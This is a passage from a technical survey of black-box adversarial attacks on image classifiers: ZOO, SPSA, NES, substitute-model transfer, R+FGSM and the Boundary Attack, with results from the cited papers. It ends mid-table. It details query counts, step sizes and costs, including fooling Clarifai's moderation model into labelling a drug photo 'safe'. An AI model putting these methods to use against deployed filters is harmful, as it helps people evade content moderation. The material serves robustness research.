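The choice of loss matters as much as the formula. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still recover differences between logits, because log pₐ − log p_b = zₐ − z_b (the denominator of softmax cancels). Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used this to estimate the gradient of the gap between the correct class's logit and its closest rival's. A step of 0.01 was enough for this loss, but they needed a step of 1.0 for cross-entropy because the loss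 often stayed the same when they changed a single pixel's value. In a ten-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network, using the logit gap fooled the model on every image, while using cross-entropy fooled it on 62%.

Their CIFAR-10 pixels ran from 0 to 255, so a step of 0.01 is a hundredth of one brightness level. A researcher can feed an image with that change directly to a network, but ordinary image files store only whole levels, so a service that accepts only those files would never receive the change.

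### ZOO: a few pixels at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, avoided computing full gradients. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, meaning optimisation that uses only a function's values. ZOO adapts the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner by replacing logits with log-probabilities, and minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · max{ maxᵢ≠ₜ log pᵢ(x) − log pₜ(x), 0 }

Here x₀ is the original image, t is the class the attacker wants, and c is a weight. The second term reaches zero once the model gives t the highest score, and then the attack only has to shrink the change to the image.

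In each iteration ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates each slope by a central difference with h = 0.0001, and updates those 128 values only. The update rule is Adam, a common optimiser that divides a running average of the slope by the square root of a running average of its square. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. One extra query for F(x) supplies the curvature for all the chosen pixels:

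∂²F/∂xᵢ² ≈ [ F(x + h·eᵢ) − 2F(x) + F(x − h·eᵢ) ] / h²

Adam usually took less time and produced smaller changes. On CIFAR-10 it made an undefended network misclassify every test image, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack. It also produced a chosen wrong class in 96.8% of attempts.

For Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues searched for a 32 × 32-pixel change and enlarged it to the size of the image, which cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. ZOO fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images in 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes, per image. Its changes were on average about three times as large as those of the white-box attack.

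They then retried an image on which this had failed. The network recognised it as a bagel with 97.0% confidence, and the target class, "grand piano", began at 0.0006%. The search started with a 32 × 32 change, moved to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, and sampled pixels more often in regions that had already changed a lot. It succeeded at iteration 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries at 256 per iteration. Without the gradual enlargement, the search had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

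### Moving pixels in groups

The Gradient Estimation attacks of Bhagoji and colleagues keep the full finite-difference gradient as a baseline and then save queries by moving many pixels together. In random grouping, the attacker splits the pixel values into random groups of k. For a group S, let v be 1 on the members of S and 0 elsewhere. Every member then receives the same estimate:

ĝⱼ = [ F(x + h·v) − F(x − h·v) ] / 2hk, for all j in S

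This estimate is the average of the group's derivatives and requires two queries per group. With groups of eight, a CIFAR-10 gradient takes 768 queries instead of 6,144. But a pixel whose derivative differs in sign from its group's average moves the wrong way.

The other saving uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. The attacker measures the slope along the top k of these directions, u₁ to uₖ, and adds the results:

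ĝ = Σᵢ { [ F(x + h·uᵢ) − F(x − h·uᵢ) ] / 2h } · uᵢ

This needs a set of images similar to the training data. On MNIST, a single-step attack succeeded 88% of the time with 100 components and 61.5% of the time with random groups, using almost the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, both methods succeeded about 67% of the time.

Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, a later version of the work, compared the attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 brightness levels:

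| Attack | Queries per image | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| One step, each pixel value separately | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, random groups of eight | 768 | 66.8% |
| Ten steps, each pixel value separately | 61,440 | 100% |
| Ten steps, random groups of eight | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Ten rough gradients therefore did better than one accurate gradient for a similar number of queries. The same paper reports that ZOO uses about 510,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, 67 times as many as the grouped attack.

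Random groups also worked against models that the team could reach only over the internet. Clarifai, a company that sells image classifiers, returned a confidence score for each category. Bhagoji and colleagues fooled its detector of unsafe images on 20 of 21 sampled images. Clarifai's content moderation model had labelled a photograph of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. The team used 197 queries and changed each pixel by at most 16 levels, and the model then labelled the photograph "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

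### Random directions: NES and SPSA

An attacker can also change every pixel at once. Two queries along a direction v measure the slope of the loss along v. Multiplying that slope by v gives a crude estimate of the whole gradient, and averaging the estimates from many random directions improves it.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). Moving both pixels up gives a slope of 3 + 1 = 4, so the estimate is (4, 4). Moving the first up and the second down gives a slope of 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimate is (2, −2). Both estimates are poor, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 1).

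Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, SPSA, works this way. The mathematician James Spall published it in 1992, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack. At each step the attacker draws n vectors vᵢ whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability and computes

ĝ = (1/n) · Σᵢ { [ F(x + h·vᵢ) − F(x − h·vᵢ) ] / 2h } · vᵢ

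The attacker then moves the image against ĝ if F is a margin to minimise, or along ĝ if F is a loss to maximise, and projects the result back into the perturbation budget.

Natural evolution strategies, NES, draw each entry from a normal distribution instead. The method starts from a different question: how would the average loss over a random cloud of images change if the centre of the cloud moved? For a cloud of points x + σu, where u holds independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the width, the answer is

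∇ₓ E[ F(x + σu) ] = (1/σ) · E[ F(x + σu) · u ]

The derivation takes one step. The average is an integral of F against the cloud's probability density, and only the density depends on x. The derivative of the density's logarithm with respect to x is u/σ, which produces the factor on the right. The formula needs no derivative of F. Sampling it in opposite pairs reduces the random error and gives almost the same estimator as SPSA:

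ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this estimate in PGD to attack Inception-v3. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, chose a wrong class at random for each, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.05. The attack made the model predict the chosen class for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. A single full finite-difference gradient would take about 46 times as many. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai then charged, the median attack would cost under $30 and the full gradient nearly $1,300.

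Ilyas and colleagues also adapted their attack to services that return scores for only the top few classes. The class the attacker wants is usually missing from that list, so there is no score to raise. Their attack therefore begins with a picture that already belongs to the wanted class and alternates between two moves. One pulls the picture closer to the original, and the other uses NES to raise the wanted class's score so that it stays on the list. With only the top class and its score visible, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, at a median of 49,624 queries. They used it to make Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", with a budget of 0.1. A version that used only labels needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

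### How accurate must the estimate be?

A direction drawn at random in d dimensions has, on average, a squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed vector. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so n of them capture about n/d of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

cos ≈ √(n/d)

With 100 directions and 3,072 pixel values, the cosine is √(100/3,072), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

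For a short step of fixed Euclidean length, the gain in loss is proportional to the cosine between the step and the true gradient. A step along this estimate therefore raises the loss about 18% as much as a step along the true gradient. The estimate takes 200 queries instead of 6,144, about 3% as many, so the gain per query is over five times as large. If each step uses new random directions, the errors also tend to cancel over many steps, while the components along the true gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same over 100 such steps, the sum of the estimates would have a cosine of about 0.87 with it. This figure is optimistic because the gradient changes as the image moves.

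PGD uses only the sign of each derivative. If all 3,072 derivatives have the same size, an estimate from 100 random sign vectors gets the sign right for about 57% of the pixels, compared with 50% for guessing. *Prior Convictions* (2018) tested a similarly small advantage by giving a random 20% of the coordinates their true sign and the rest a random sign, so about 60% were right. A single PGD step under the ℓ∞ norm then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

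In the NES attack on Inception-v3, each step used a population of 50 images, or 25 opposite pairs. In 268,203 dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is then only about 0.01. The attack still worked because it took a median of about 230 steps and used momentum, which carries part of each estimate into the next step. *AutoZOOM* (2018) likewise replaced ZOO's pixel-by-pixel estimates with an average over q random directions, and analysed the trade-off between estimation error and number of queries in choosing q.

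### Why a finite step gets past a staircase

Estimating a gradient does not alone defeat masking. A finite difference with a very small step reproduces the true derivative, including its faults. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples, which tends to mask gradients. A one-step attack using the exact gradient fooled the network on 8.9% of images, and one using the estimated gradient fooled it on 8.5%. With ten steps, both attacks fooled it on every image. The improvement came from the extra steps, since the estimated gradient worked about as well as the exact one.

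Shattered gradients require a longer step. In one dimension, the central difference is exactly the derivative of a moving average:

[ F(x + h) − F(x − h) ] / 2h = d/dx { (1/2h) · ∫ F(s) ds, for s from x − h to x + h }

The moving average of a staircase is continuous, so it has a usable slope even though the staircase does not, except where x + h or x − h falls exactly on a jump. The attacker in effect follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the loss, and h sets the amount of smoothing.

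The rounding function g(x) = floor(10x)/10 from the earlier sections shows the effect at x = 0.43:

h = 0.01: [ g(0.44) − g(0.42) ] / 0.02 = (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.02 = 0

h = 0.1: [ g(0.53) − g(0.33) ] / 0.2 = (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 1

The short step stays on one stair, so it gives a slope of zero. The long step spans two edges and gives a slope of 1, which BPDA had to assume. A step equal to the usual budget of 0.031 just reaches the edge at 0.40 and gives a slope of about 1.6, which is too large but has the right sign. The attacker can use steps longer than the budget to estimate the slope, since only the final image has to stay within it.

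The same argument holds for whole images. NES estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over random perturbations of width σ. SPSA's expected estimate for a pixel is that pixel's central difference, averaged over random shifts of all the other pixels. Both methods therefore need a step that suits the mask. ZOO's step of 0.0001 would be useless against rounding to tenths, because it would change the rounded result for only about 0.2% of evenly spread pixel values. A step of 0.01 would change it for about 20%.

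A step that is too long also smooths away details of the loss that are narrower than the step. This can make the attack fail, because a model's adversarial examples may lie in one of those narrow regions. The best step is therefore longer than the stairs but shorter than the features of the loss that the attack depends on, and the attacker usually has to find it by trial and error.

### Uesato and colleagues: obscurity to an adversary

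Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to know whether published defences had removed adversarial examples or only hidden them from the attacks in their evaluations. They defined the adversarial risk of a model m as its loss on the worst image within the budget, averaged over the data:

L = E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y) ], where x′ ranges over all images within ε of x

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. An evaluator substitutes the image f(x) that some particular attack f finds, and so measures a surrogate:

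L̂(f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ]

A model's obscurity to an adversary f is the difference between its true risk L and its surrogate risk L̂(f), the risk measured using f. This difference can't be negative, because an attack can only underestimate the true risk, just as it can only overestimate robust accuracy. A researcher who chooses between designs by their surrogate risk may therefore select for obscurity. A model is called transparent if some efficient attack gives a surrogate risk close to the true risk.

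L is unknown, so the obscurity is also unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on both. If a model gets 25% of images wrong under the original attack and 90% wrong under a stronger one, its obscurity to the original attack is at least 65 percentage points.

They also argued that an evaluator can often predict obscurity from a defence's design by asking whether the original attack would have found adversarial examples if there were any. This is doubtful if the attack was computed on a different model from the one under test, or if the defence uses discrete operations or long loops, which make a network hard to attack for the same reasons that they would make it hard to train. On these grounds they expected four defences to be obscured but did not suspect this of adversarial training.

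Their SPSA attack minimised the correct class's logit minus the highest rival logit. It used a step of 0.01, averaged 8,192 gradient estimates per iteration, and updated the image with Adam for at most 100 iterations. Each estimate takes two queries, so a full run could need over 1.6 million queries, though many attacks finished within ten iterations. They reran each defence's original attack under common conditions to get the "before" figures, so these differ slightly from the published ones.

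| Defence | Images and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy before | Stronger attack | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD on the whole model | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradient descent on the expected loss | 1% |
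| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

SPSA accounts for only two of the four collapses in accuracy. JPEG compression rounds away detail, and its earlier evaluation had used adversarial examples made on the classifier without compression. SPSA queried the classifier with compression in place, and accuracy fell from 15% to zero.

The PixelDefend result is more convincing because an independent attack produced a similar one. Athalye and colleagues had reached 9% with BPDA at essentially the same budget, and SPSA reached 10% without a stand-in for the purifier. Both figures come from reimplementations of PixelDefend. Uesato and colleagues ran the purification by gradient descent instead of pixel by pixel, and tested only 100 images because every query requires a complete purification. They warned that a longer search might find more adversarial examples, so the defence's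 slowness can make it look more robust than it is.

The guided denoiser, a network trained to clean images before classification, had won the NIPS 2017 competition in which random resizing came second. The denoiser was differentiable, but the original "white-box" test computed its attack on the classifier alone, and nobody had run PGD through both parts together. The averaging method from the previous section defeated random resizing. Uesato and colleagues also defeated a detector based on PixelDefend's generative model. It had flagged 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples with a 1% false-alarm rate, but it flagged none once PGD optimised the image's likelihood along with the misclassification.

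Against adversarial training, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, and there were only 0.2% of images on which SPSA fooled the model and PGD did not. This would be expected if the gradient were already a good guide. The paper called the evidence "far from conclusive", since both methods could miss the same examples.

An appendix compares SPSA, NES and ZOO on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and up to 300 iterations. With 2,048 estimates per iteration, SPSA and NES each reduced accuracy to 2%, while ZOO reduced it to 43%. With 8,192, SPSA and NES reduced it to 0% and ZOO to 10%. This version of ZOO lacked the enlargement and sampling techniques its designers used on ImageNet, so the comparison mostly shows the advantage of changing all the pixels at once. The team concluded that the choice of estimator mattered relatively little.

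Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA less effective than Uesato and colleagues did. With 7,680 queries on CIFAR-10, it fooled their network on 88.0% of images, compared with 99.0% for random groups, and it was more sensitive to step sizes. However, they used only two queries per step over thousands of steps, while Uesato and colleagues averaged thousands of estimates before each step. Dividing the same number of queries differently among steps could explain much of the disagreement.

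Li, Li and colleagues (2019) extended the idea of a smoothed loss in *NATTACK*, which searches for a probability distribution around the image whose samples are likely to be adversarial, instead of a single adversarial example. They tested the attack on two undefended networks and 13 defended ones, and reported that it beat the best existing black-box and white-box attacks in most cases. Its success against white-box attacks suggests that many of them had been following poor gradients. Adversarial training remained among the best defences.

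### Plateaus and noise

Finite differences also have weaknesses. Brendel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that many robust training methods surround the data with sharp-edged plateaus where the scores hardly change, which spoil both the gradient and numerical estimates of it. They added that a defender can severely impede the estimate by building random elements into the model, such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random.

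On a plateau, both queries in every pair return the same score, so every difference is zero and averaging more of them still gives zero. A longer step helps if it reaches past the plateau's edge, as it did for the rounding function. But if the edge lies far outside the perturbation budget, crossing it may provide little information about the images within the budget.

Defensive distillation can create a wide plateau. In the earlier two-class example, the correct class led by 200 logits, but in 32-bit arithmetic the other class's stored probability rises above 0 only when the lead falls below about 103. An attacker who receives probabilities would have to remove almost half the lead before the scores changed. Taking logarithms does not help, because the logarithm of a stored zero is minus infinity. If the model returned its logits, the plateau would disappear and ordinary finite differences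 would work.

Attackers can also create plateaus by accident. Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as (1 + tanh w)/2 and searching over w. This curve is nearly flat at both ends, where most pixels of a black-and-white digit lie. When Chen and colleagues used it on MNIST, the estimated gradients vanished because numerical precision was too low. They went back to adjusting pixels directly and clipping the result. Services that round or falsify their scores create plateaus on purpose. When probabilities were rounded to two decimals, Bhagoji and colleagues' attacks succeeded at most 28.0% of the time, though the researchers had not adapted their settings to the rounding.

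Noise is easier to deal with. Suppose that a randomised defence adds an independent error with standard deviation s to every score. The error in a central difference then has standard deviation

s / (√2 · h)

With s = 0.01, a step of 0.01 gives an error of about 0.7. ZOO's step of 0.0001 gives an error of about 71, which would hide any ordinary slope. A step of 0.1 reduces the error to 0.07 without any extra queries. Averaging m repeats of each measurement divides the error by √m, so an attacker who kept the step at 0.01 would need 100 repeats to reach the same error.

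Noise also affects estimates from random directions less than pixel-by-pixel estimates. Each pair of queries in SPSA contributes to the estimate for every pixel, rather than just one, so averaging over 3,072 pairs reduces the noise from the scores by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. The error from using random directions remains, but it would be there without the defence too. Attackers can therefore use more queries to recover the accuracy lost to added randomness, as long as the average score still changes with the image.

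## Can a substitute model supply the missing gradient?

Finite differences fail when the target's scores do not change between queries, and the label-only version of NES needed a median of 2.7 million queries per image. An attacker can instead train a substitute model to give the same labels as the target, run any white-box attack on the substitute, and transfer the adversarial examples to the target.

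### Building the substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the target's labels and has none of its training data. They first tried querying random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs. They therefore started from a small set of realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and repeated three steps:

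1. Query the target for the label O(x) of every new input x.
2. Train the substitute F from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
3. Create new inputs by moving the existing ones a short distance, in a direction that changes the substitute's output.

They called the third step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If S_ρ is the set of inputs after ρ rounds, the next set is

S_ρ₊₁ = S_ρ ∪ { x + λ · sign( J_F(x)[O(x)] ), for every x in S_ρ }

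J_F(x) is the substitute's Jacobian, and [O(x)] selects its row for the class the target assigned to x. With a step size λ of 0.1, every pixel with a non-zero derivative changes by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's output for that class. The target then labels the new input. If the substitute predicted a different label, the next round of training corrects the substitute.

Each round doubles the set, so n starting images require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues ran the first σ rounds in full and then extended only κ randomly chosen inputs per round, which takes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds, this raised the share of test images on which a substitute agreed with its target neural network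 from 78% to 89%.

### Attacks on three commercial services

MetaMind, Amazon and Google each offered a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data and hosted it on the company's servers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to all three and attacked the resulting models. MetaMind's network classified 94.97% of digits correctly. A substitute whose training set started with 150 MNIST test images reached only 81.20% accuracy after six rounds, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made from it with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. A second substitute, whose training set started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, took 6,400 queries and reached 67.00% accuracy. MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples.

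The Amazon and Google models misclassified these percentages of transferred examples, again at ε = 0.3:

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

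These rates slightly overstate the attack's success. They include the 5% to 8% of digits that the targets misclassified even without an attack, and a budget of 0.3 is about ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and is unusually easy to fool. But the attacker needs to query the target only while training the substitute. The team then attacked all 10,000 test images without further queries, whereas ZOO and NES need new queries for every image.

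### Why the mask does not carry over

The fast gradient sign method produces the same adversarial example from two networks whose derivatives have the same signs. Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs agreed more often than they would by chance. Their chi-square statistic, which grows as the agreement departs from chance, was at least 61,403 for every pair of substitute and target, compared with 596 for two sets of random signs. Agreement was highest near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and adversarial examples from substitutes that agreed less with the target also transferred less well.

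That explains transfer between ordinary networks. A masked target's derivatives are useless to match, but the attacker doesn't need them because the substitute learns from labels, which depend only on where the target's decision boundary lies.

Suppose a target labels a pixel "bright" if its value, rounded down to the nearest tenth, is at least 0.5. The target's score has a slope of zero at 0.43. An attacker queries a few values on both sides of 0.50 and fits a logistic regression to the results. The fitted curve is smooth and rises everywhere, including at 0.43, so the attacker knows to brighten the pixel.

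In defensive distillation, resetting the temperature to 1 removes the gradient but changes no labels, so the attacker builds the same substitute whether or not the temperature is reset. Papernot and colleagues, four of whom had also proposed the defence, trained distilled networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on these networks, but succeeded at every temperature when they used a substitute.

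Some targets are harder to copy than others. A neural-network substitute agreed with a decision tree, which has no gradient, on only 63% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for four other kinds of model. Randomness in the target can also make copying harder. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes a different way to train substitutes for defences that obfuscate gradients. Against three versions of a defence that deletes random input features, attacks using these substitutes succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often as the original substitute attack at the same level of distortion.

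Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, ran substitute attacks on nine later defences, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Their attacker was stronger than Papernot's because it had up to 100% of the training images and relabelled them by querying the defence. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under attack by fewer than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. One of the seven, k-Winner-Take-All, masks gradients with a discontinuous activation function, and it did about as well as no defence or slightly worse.

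The largest gain on CIFAR-10, 66.7 points, came from Buffer Zones, which makes several classifiers vote and rejects any image on which they disagree. Mahmood and colleagues pointed out that a rejected image gives the attacker no label to train on. Buffer Zones also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 17 points.

### A mask made by single-step training

Adversarial training can itself produce gradient masking that transfer attacks bypass. Madry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, which take many gradient computations per image. Earlier researchers had used a single gradient step to save time on ImageNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can minimise its training loss either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface on which the single step produces a harmless image. The second is possible because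 the attack uses the gradient of the network being trained, so the network's weights determine how strong the attack is.

They tested two ImageNet architectures, each with and without single-step training, at a budget of 16/256. Their main attack, Step-LL, takes one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. The last column gives the result for the most successful of 20 attacks transferred from other networks.

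| Network | No attack | Step-LL, white-box | Step-LL after a random step, white-box | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 40.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 34.5 |

On the ordinary networks, Step-LL with access to the weights did more damage than any transferred attack. Single-step training reversed this. With full access to the trained Inception v3, Step-LL raised its error by less than 5 points, while adversarial examples transferred from other networks raised it by almost 19.

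The trained network still had a gradient, but it pointed in an unhelpful direction. The gradient's average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary Inception v3, while the cosine between the single-step change and the change found by a multi-step attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss and found sharp curvature close to the image, which hid the direction in which the loss rises over longer distances.

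The same thing happened on MNIST, which casts doubt on an earlier result. Papernot and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on single-step examples with ε = 0.3. Transferred examples of that size fooled it only 1.31% of the time, and they concluded that training on large changes stops the substitute attack. But one of Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST networks, trained at the same ε, misclassified 3.7% of single-step examples computed on itself and 29.3% of those computed on a network with a different architecture.

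### R+FGSM: a random step first

If the misleading curvature is confined to a small region around the image, an attacker with the weights can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(u), where u holds a random normal number for each pixel

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ L(x′, y)), with the gradient taken at x′

The two steps add up to at most ε, so the result stays within the budget. Suppose the loss generally rises as a pixel gets brighter, but decreases with brightness within 0.005 of the pixel's original value. The derivative at the original image is negative, so the fast gradient sign method darkens the pixel. A random step of 8/256, or about 0.031, in either direction moves the pixel outside this range, where the derivative is positive, so the second step brightens the pixel.

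The random step wastes part of the budget. When α is half of ε, as in the ImageNet tests, a pixel whose two steps disagree ends up where it began, which happens to about half the pixels if the signs are unrelated. Yet the random step made the attack stronger on all the ImageNet networks. In the variant that aims at the least likely class, adding it raised the error of the single-step-trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without a random one reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step for this network. On the trained Inception-ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps caused more errors than the randomised attack, 41.6% against 37.5%.

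Training on R+FGSM examples did not solve the problem at first. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of such examples, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 18.0%. Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2020 that Wong and colleagues had since tuned the step size, stopped training early and reported robustness comparable to that from multi-step training. But *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that models trained with this approach often still learned to obfuscate their gradients, and then had no robustness to gradient-free attacks.

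### Training against transferred examples

Tramèr and colleagues also proposed a defence called ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, the training program randomly picks either the current network or one of several already trained networks and computes the adversarial examples on it. Updating the current network's weights cannot weaken the examples computed on the already trained networks.

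For Inception-ResNet v2, this cut the error under the best transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. The error with no attack was 20.2%. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, worked about as well as before, so the method helped only against attackers without the weights. The network ranked first among 70 entries in the first development round of the NIPS 2017 competition, and most of the final entries built on it, including the one that used random resizing.

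The protection depended on transfer being weak. In 2017, multi-step examples transferred poorly between ImageNet networks, and the random step reduced transfer further. Researchers then found ways to make examples less specific to the substitute, such as adding momentum to the attack or varying the image between steps. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that, by 2020, the best of these attacks had reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%.

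### How well does transfer work now?

Transfer has generally been harder on complex images. In MNIST tests by Tramèr and colleagues, examples made on another architecture fooled one undefended network 61.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for single-step examples made on the network itself. On ImageNet, the best transferred attack raised Inception v3's error by 29 percentage points, while direct Step-LL raised it by 48. The perturbation budget was nearly five times as large on MNIST, however, so the dataset may not account for the whole difference. Papernot and colleagues also found that building a substitute takes more queries when the inputs have more dimensions.

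Recent studies show that the choice of substitute strongly affects how well attacks transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional and transformer models and found that examples from adversarially trained substitutes transferred significantly better than examples from ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite for single-step adversarial training. The two findings are compatible if the newer models' training left them with informative gradients. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still uses ensemble-trained Inception models as targets, and reports a 10.30% increase in attack success against adversarially trained models in an experiment with transformer substitutes.

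Transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed (*Contract And Conquer*, 2026), and they can fail on a simple task. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. They trained a convolutional substitute on the target's labels, much as Papernot and colleagues had done, and used it to attack a transformer. At a budget of 16/255, the transformer still classified every image correctly. Three attacks that queried it directly, two of which used only its labels, cut its accuracy to about 50% at the same budget. Acharya and colleagues also found that models that resisted attacks from a single substitute misclassified examples made on other models, so a different substitute might have succeeded.

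## How do random walks find adversarial examples without a gradient?

An attacker who sees only labels can search for adversarial examples by querying the target model directly, instead of training a substitute. Small changes to the original image usually leave its correct label unchanged, so they give the attacker no guidance. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, however different from the original, and moves it towards the original in small random steps. It keeps only the steps after which the model still misclassifies the image.

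### The Boundary Attack

If any wrong label will do, the attacker starts from noise, choosing every pixel value at random from the full brightness range and trying again if the model gives the noise the original's label. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, a photograph from that class is the starting point. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for each pixel value, and scale the whole set so that its Euclidean length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original.
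2. Add these numbers to the current image, then adjust the result so that it is as far from the original as before. The image has moved sideways, around a sphere centred on the original.
3. Move the image straight towards the original by a fraction γ of the distance.
4. Send the result to the model and keep it if the model still misclassifies it. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.

The attack needs only a yes or no from each query, so an attacker can replace "the label is wrong" with any other yes-or-no test. Brendel and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether the correct class has dropped out of the model's top few guesses, or whether a speech recogniser gets too many words wrong.

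The right step sizes depend on the shape of the boundary, so the attack keeps adjusting them. To set δ, it checks whether images are still misclassified after the sideways move alone. Near a flat boundary, about half should be. If far fewer are, the boundary bends within the length of one step and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more are, it increases δ. It adjusts γ in the same way, using the success rate of the inward moves. As the image nears the original, only smaller and smaller inward moves succeed, and the attack has converged when γ approaches zero.

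### A walk in two dimensions

Suppose an input has only two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the model misclassifies every point whose first value is greater than 1. The nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond (1, 0), at a distance of 1. The attack is at (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. Its sideways step is 0.4 long, so δ = 0.2, and its inward move is 5%.

The line from the original to the current point has direction (0.6, 0.8), so the two sideways directions are (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). A step in the first direction leads to (0.88, 1.84), and rescaling this point to a distance of 2 from the original gives (0.86, 1.80). The first value is now below 1, so the model classifies the point correctly and the attack rejects it. A step in the second direction leads to (1.52, 1.36), which rescales to (1.49, 1.33). The model still misclassifies this point. Moving it 5%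 closer to the original gives (1.42, 1.27) and reduces the distance from 2 to 1.9. The model misclassifies this point too, so the attack keeps it.

Once the distance falls to 1.04, a 5% inward move would end at 0.988, and the model correctly classifies every input that close to the original. Every inward move then fails until the attack reduces γ.

One of the two sideways directions in this example leads towards (1, 0), so a random choice is right half the time. But ResNet-50 usually takes a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, and a random step in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. A sideways step of length 0.4 typically moves the image only 0.4/√150,528, or about 0.001, in the useful direction.

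### How small are the changes, and how many queries do they take?

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They scored each attack by the median squared change per pixel value, so comparing the lengths of the changes requires taking the square root of the scores.

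| Network | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Boundary Attack | Length of the Boundary Attack's change relative to Carlini and Wagner's |
|---|---|---|---|
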